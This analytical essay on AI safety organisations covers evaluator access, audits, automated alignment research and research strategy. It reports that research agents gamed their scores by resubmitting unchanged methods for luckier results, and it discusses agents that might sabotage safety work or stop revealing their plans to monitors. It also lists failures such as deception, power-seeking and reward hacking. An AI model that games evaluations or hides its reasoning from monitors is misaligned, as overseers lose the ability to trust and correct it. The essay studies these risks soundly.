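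Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers. But the commentators hadn't seen the evidence. The disappearing messages fit both accounts, since a person might use them to hide a leak or to keep an employer from reading frank but permitted criticism. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by showing its evidence to someone both sides trust.

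Whoever is right, the dismissals may make evaluation harder. If ten employees know about a problem, and each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If the employees become nervous and each one's chance falls to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. Clear written rules on what employees may say would prevent some of this loss, even at a company with many secrets to protect.

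The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to stop working with METR. It had not done so by 22 October, when METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one Redwood employee ran the test and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's cooperation is only mildly reassuring, because it may have agreed to the test before the dismissals.

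### Embedded evaluators

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for long periods with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would expand outside access too. Anthropic then agreed to give METR's staff what it called "employee-like access", which includes office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architecture.

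This arrangement solves some of the problems of the August investigation. An evaluator who is already in the building doesn't have to wait for an invitation after something goes wrong, or try to understand a company in six days. Anthropic's instruction to its employees also gives them the kind of written permission that the researchers at OpenAI say they lacked. But the exception for architecture matters because the three researchers worried that new architectures would make models harder to monitor. An evaluator who isn't allowed to discuss architecture could be the last to learn of such a change.

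Embedding could also make the shortage of evaluators worse for a while. METR lists 27 technical staff. If it embedded three of them in each of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, 15 would be left for everything else, including designing new tests. METR can't easily hire more staff. Barnes has explained that it struggles to compete with the salaries AI companies offer, so its recruiting depends partly on its fundraising.

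Better access makes evaluation more tractable, because each evaluator can learn more. It also increases the number of useful jobs, so evaluation can still be neglected even though the field has more money. The next donation may do more good than before, as long as it pays for people who would not otherwise have become evaluators.

People who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share their view of what is normal. An evaluator could rotate its employees between companies, and have its reports on each company reviewed by colleagues who have never worked there. Both measures need more staff, so they are easier for a larger organisation, or for several that cooperate.

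### If the law required audits

Embedded evaluators depend on a company's permission, which it can withdraw. In the United States, President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, but METR wants more than that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on companies to record every incident in which an agent misbehaves and to examine the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. The LessWrong reader who wanted investigators like those for plane crashes proposed making this compulsory for incidents above a certain severity.

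A law of this kind would bring a lot of money into auditing, because every company would have to obtain audits, and accountants, consultants and security firms would all want to supply them. Routine audits would soon stop being neglected, but auditors might not become any more independent. Listed companies already must have their accounts audited by outside firms, and they usually choose and pay these auditors themselves. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years while earning large fees from the company, and both firms collapsed after the fraud came out.

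A law would make auditors more independent if it had a public body choose the auditor, collect the fee from the company and decide what must stay secret. The company would still know more than the auditor, but could no longer punish a harsh report by hiring somebody else. The public body would need people who understand frontier models well enough to judge a company's claim that a passage is too dangerous to publish. The UK AI Security Institute has some people with this expertise. METR already has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

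Specialists would then have less reason to do standard audits, just as they have little reason to build a company's everyday security tools. They could instead design tests for others to run, as METR originally wanted to do. They could also check whether commercial auditors find deliberately planted flaws. If an auditor finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, the public learns much more about how far to trust its clean reports than it could from reading them.

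Until there is such a law, an evaluator's strongest protection is the agreement it signs before starting work. The evaluator should insist on the right to publish who set the questions, what access it had and whether the company removed anything important. If the company refuses, the evaluator should decline the work, because a report without this information could make the company look safer than the evidence warrants.

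## When AI systems do part of the safety research

METR can't easily hire more evaluators, and most other specialist organisations are short of people too. AI agents may soon relieve the shortage. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that autonomous agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. It argued that alignment has more exciting research directions than people to pursue them, so the hours researchers spend on well-specified problems are hours they can't spend on other promising work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that models already help to build their successors, which raises the question of how alignment research can keep up. If agents can do some of this research for a few dollars an hour, specialist organisations shouldn't choose projects on the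 assumption that only people will work on them.

### Agents with a score to improve

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude agents a broader job. They chose ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
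| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power-seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
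| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. They began with a literature survey written by four separate agents. Each of the five then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted its score where the other four could see and build on it. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use data from the tests. Another Claude model read their code before each run to enforce this.

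Chen and colleagues measured success on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. If a perfect score is 1, a method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks gets zero. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through invented conversations.

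The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on the unseen benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts.

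For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They averaged 2.5 years of experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, six researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%.

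Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and could improve on whatever worked. With more attempts, the agents were also more likely to get a high score by luck. If every method were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would look about 13 points better than it really was, and the best of four only about 5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and add that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

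The prices matter more to a small organisation than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Not counting the chips, five agents working for 48 hours each would therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher would earn in eight hours.

It is less clear that the agents could do without human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, but the agents in both had read the same literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used a single technique that people had already published.

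In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, its best data had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic's training had to deal with many problems besides these ten.

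### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it questions that came without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned the structure of a model's personas and how well people can control them, which is close to the Center on Long-Term Risk's subject. The other concerned how to detect changes in the data a model receives. Each agent had six days, rented chips, web access and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

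The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

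Both agents started with hypotheses similar to the original authors', but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, based on small datasets they had written or selected themselves. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent even half of the budget for running the model. Their AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the one reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

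Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so they weren't specific to Claude. But both companies have since released stronger models, and the collaborators' poor prediction about engineering suggests that nobody should be confident about which part of research AI agents will learn next.

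Since the same model did well in one study and badly in the other, the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents found out soon after each half-hour training run whether an idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was convincing and whether to start again. An organisation that wants to know whether its project can be automated could ask how quickly and reliably somebody would notice a wrong answer.

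### The price of a proof

When a mathematician writes a proof in a language called Lean, a computer can verify every step, even if the proof answers an open question. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

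The three hours don't include failures. If each family answers one problem, and the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, each success took about 32 hours of computing, still far less than the months a mathematician might need. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier OpenAI release from the summer, says that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices. Willison (2026) read this as up to $2,000 for each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent the money on without success.

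About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI says some of the others may contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Mathematicians hadn't yet confirmed the claims about famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, when International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

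Formal checking establishes that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the result is new or that the definitions are useful. All ten of the summer's results had Lean proofs, yet experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the October release don't vouch for its proofs. They have also asked companies to stop trying advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports.

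For the kind of theory MIRI used to do, cheap proofs would help less than one might expect from these prices. Yudkowsky guessed that half the work on the Löbian obstacle was stating the problem. If the same is true of a problem that takes 100 hours, and AI makes the solving ten times faster, the total falls only to 55 hours, because people still have to spend 50 hours stating the problem. Lean could verify a theorem about when an agent should trust its successor, but people would still have to judge whether the agent in the theorem resembles the ones companies build.

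### Comparative advantage with automated theory

In the earlier invented example, the company can produce 5 theory results or 20 security tools in a year, and the specialist can produce 4 results or 2 tools. If AI multiplies the company's theory output by ten, to 50, the company gives up 0.4 tools for each theory result instead of 4. The specialist still gives up 0.5, so its comparative advantage switches from theory to security tools.

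| What AI speeds up tenfold | Company's cost of one theory result | Specialist's cost of one theory result | Comparative advantage in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 tools | 0.5 tools | Specialist |
| The company's theory | 0.4 tools | 0.5 tools | Company |
| Both parties' theory | 0.4 tools | 0.05 tools | Specialist |
| The company's theory and tools | 4 tools | 0.5 tools | Specialist |

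Switching the specialist from theory to tools adds very little. Suppose the world needs 4 theory results a year. The company can now produce them in 8% of its time and build 18.4 tools in the rest. The specialist's 2 tools bring the total to 20.4. If the specialist ignores the change and keeps doing theory, the company builds 20 tools, so the total is only 0.4 lower. An organisation of mathematicians would lose far more by retraining everybody as security engineers.

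The switch also depends on the specialist having no AI of its own. With the same AI as the company, it could produce 40 theory results a year, and its comparative advantage would return to theory. Weaker AI could be enough. If AI makes the company m times as productive in theory, the specialist keeps the advantage as long as its own theory output grows by more than a factor of m / 8. When m is 10, that means an increase of just over 25%. The specialist can buy access to Claude Opus 4.8, though not to OpenAI's mathematics model, and Chen and colleagues have published the software their agents used.

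If AI makes theory faster to produce, each result is also likely to be worth less. When both parties use AI for theory, splitting the work is best only if a theory result is worth between a twentieth and two fifths of a tool, instead of between half a tool and four tools. If people still value a result at one tool, both parties should now do theory, but the fortieth result in a year is unlikely to be as useful as the fourth. AI will probably speed up other work too. If it also makes the company ten times faster at building tools, the company again gives up four tools for each theory result, and the original division of labour is best again.

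This last case may be the most realistic, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents were better at engineering than at anything else. If AI makes both proofs and tools easy to produce, specialists should probably concentrate on deciding what to prove or build and on noticing when the result is wrong.

### Leaving problems for later

Safety organisations could postpone work that AI agents will soon do well. In 2013, Karnofsky recommended leaving much of the safety problem until more advanced AI could help. Suppose a project would take a team 12 months today but only one month with a better model. If the model arrives in nine months, a team that waits will finish two months sooner and can spend the first nine months on something else. If it arrives in 18 months, waiting delays the result by seven months, which may be too late.

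In October, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours (2026) urged staff at AI companies to ask whether events had made their projects outdated, and to move at once if their current work wasn't their best chance to delay AI that improves itself or to keep it from ending badly. That is good advice for an engineer who can change teams in a week, but it is harder for a specialist organisation to follow, because it has promised its funders particular work and its staff may have spent years learning to do it.

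Postponing also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. Chen and colleagues expect automated alignment research to slow down as the problems get harder, because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment take much longer. Feedback on a model's abilities is easier to get than feedback on its safety, so capabilities may improve faster than safety even if agents work on both. If every safety organisation postpones the same problems to the same year, they will all need computing power at once, mostly from companies that also want it for their next model.

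Agents may also depend on published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. This is a single comparison, so the difference may be due to chance, but it fits the agents' tendency to refine techniques that people had already published. Researchers may therefore help by publishing crude methods now, which agents could refine later.

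### Preparing tests and judging results

Specialists could instead build what automated research will need, such as sets of benchmarks that measure the same failure in different ways. In the August study, agents' methods generalised to other tests when the agents had several of these benchmarks to improve on, but not when they had only one. Once people have built a set, agents can use it for hundreds of attempts.

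Companies will build these sets for failures that customers notice. They have less reason to build one for spite between AI systems, which the Center on Long-Term Risk has been studying. If the Center could turn its experiments into four or five varied tests, AI agents could search for training methods that reduce spite, and even a small organisation could afford the search. Chen and colleagues also hope to have AI turn a few examples of a new failure into a test, though someone would still have to recognise the first examples as a failure.

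Judging results may be harder than writing tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could fail even if the agents are honest and capable. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people are bad at judging, so the agents' work might look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that isn't safe.

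The share of accepted results that are wrong depends heavily on the reviewers. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results on a subject with good tests. A tenth are wrong, and reviewers reject 80% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. About 2% of the accepted results are then wrong. On a vaguer subject, suppose half the results are wrong and reviewers catch only 30% of those. Then 41% of the accepted results are wrong, and doubling the agents' output wouldn't change that share. If the reviewers learned to catch 90% of the errors, the share would fall to 9%.

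*Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using automated researchers to improve the methods for evaluating their own work. A specialist organisation could start with tasks that have known answers, for example by hiding errors in research reports and having agents compete to find them. The agents would get the quick feedback they need, and the organisation would learn which kinds of error its reviewers miss. Success with planted errors wouldn't prove that anyone could find natural ones, which may be subtler.

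Specialists also have an advantage in judging this work because they don't sell the models. In the August study, Claude proposed the methods, checked the code and looked for cheating. Chen and colleagues took sensible precautions, such as hiding one benchmark from the agents, and published their code and benchmarks. But if a company argues that a model is safe because its automated researchers fixed it, outsiders will want an independent judge. The method Kirgis and colleagues used would suit a small organisation, which could find researchers with unpublished papers and pay them to grade what the agents produce.

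Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, from September, announces Project Tailwind, in which Coefficient Giving offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. It also says that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is starting a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and expand to between 30 and 100 for September 2027. The post calls this work "un-automatable". That is hard to believe of the proofs after OpenAI's release a few weeks later, but it is more plausible for the definitions, and the institute would do well to hire people who are good at writing definitions.

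Grantmakers have the same shortage of judgement. In March, Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people decide on AI safety grants. If they direct the $1.8 billion that the funder bulletin estimates for 2026, each is responsible for $30 million to $60 million a year on average. They also recruit founders and design grants, so they have little time to check whether a large amount of automated research is any good. An organisation that could check it for them would influence far more money than it spends.

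### Working as if time were short

Others think there may be no time for long projects, automated or not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote on 19 November that if trends continue, superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year, though they might not. On this view, a specialist organisation should drop work that will take years and build whatever fallback measures it can finish in months.

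How much this changes the choice depends on the yearly chance that such AI arrives. Suppose a team can either spend three years on one ambitious project or finish a modest fallback measure every six months, and work is useful only if it is ready before the AI arrives. With no deadline, the ambitious project is the better choice if it is worth more than six fallbacks. That threshold rises to about eight if the AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and to about 17 if the chance is 50%. If agents make both kinds of work three times as fast, the threshold at 50% falls to about eight. Automation therefore removes much of the disadvantage that short timelines create for long projects, provided the agents come well before the danger.

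The calculation assumes that a quick fallback will be useful when it's needed. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, by contrast, supports technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. By this standard, a fallback that such a system could easily get around is worth almost nothing, however soon it is ready.

In May, Braun (2026) wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that he wished the typical safety researcher were much more ambitious, and complained that jobs and funding reward caution. Buck Shlegeris replied that he was glad the Alignment Research Center had attempted its theory, but that interpretability had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. He thought interpretability's air of ambition had made the research worse. He and Braun could both want ambitious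 projects and still disagree about which ones are worth doing.

Quick fallbacks are most worth developing where they protect the automated research itself. An agent that does safety research could cheat, as Claude did in 2.4% of the attempts in August, and a more capable one might sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues caught their agents largely because the agents wrote down what they were planning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do this. Monitoring methods that a specialist can develop in a few months would be useful even if they never restrain a superintelligence, because they only have to work on the agents that help prepare for one.

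An organisation that plans only for a short deadline also has to consider what happens if progress stalls. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft thought the chance was "not that low" and reported an estimate of 10% from Claude. Such a crash would hurt AI safety funders badly, because much of their wealth depends on AI. Another commenter said this might not matter, since money would do much less good in that world. But a crash would probably also mean that self-improving AI was further away, which would make long projects more valuable just as the money for them ran out. A funder who takes the 10% estimate seriously could pay a few researchers on long projects several years in advance.
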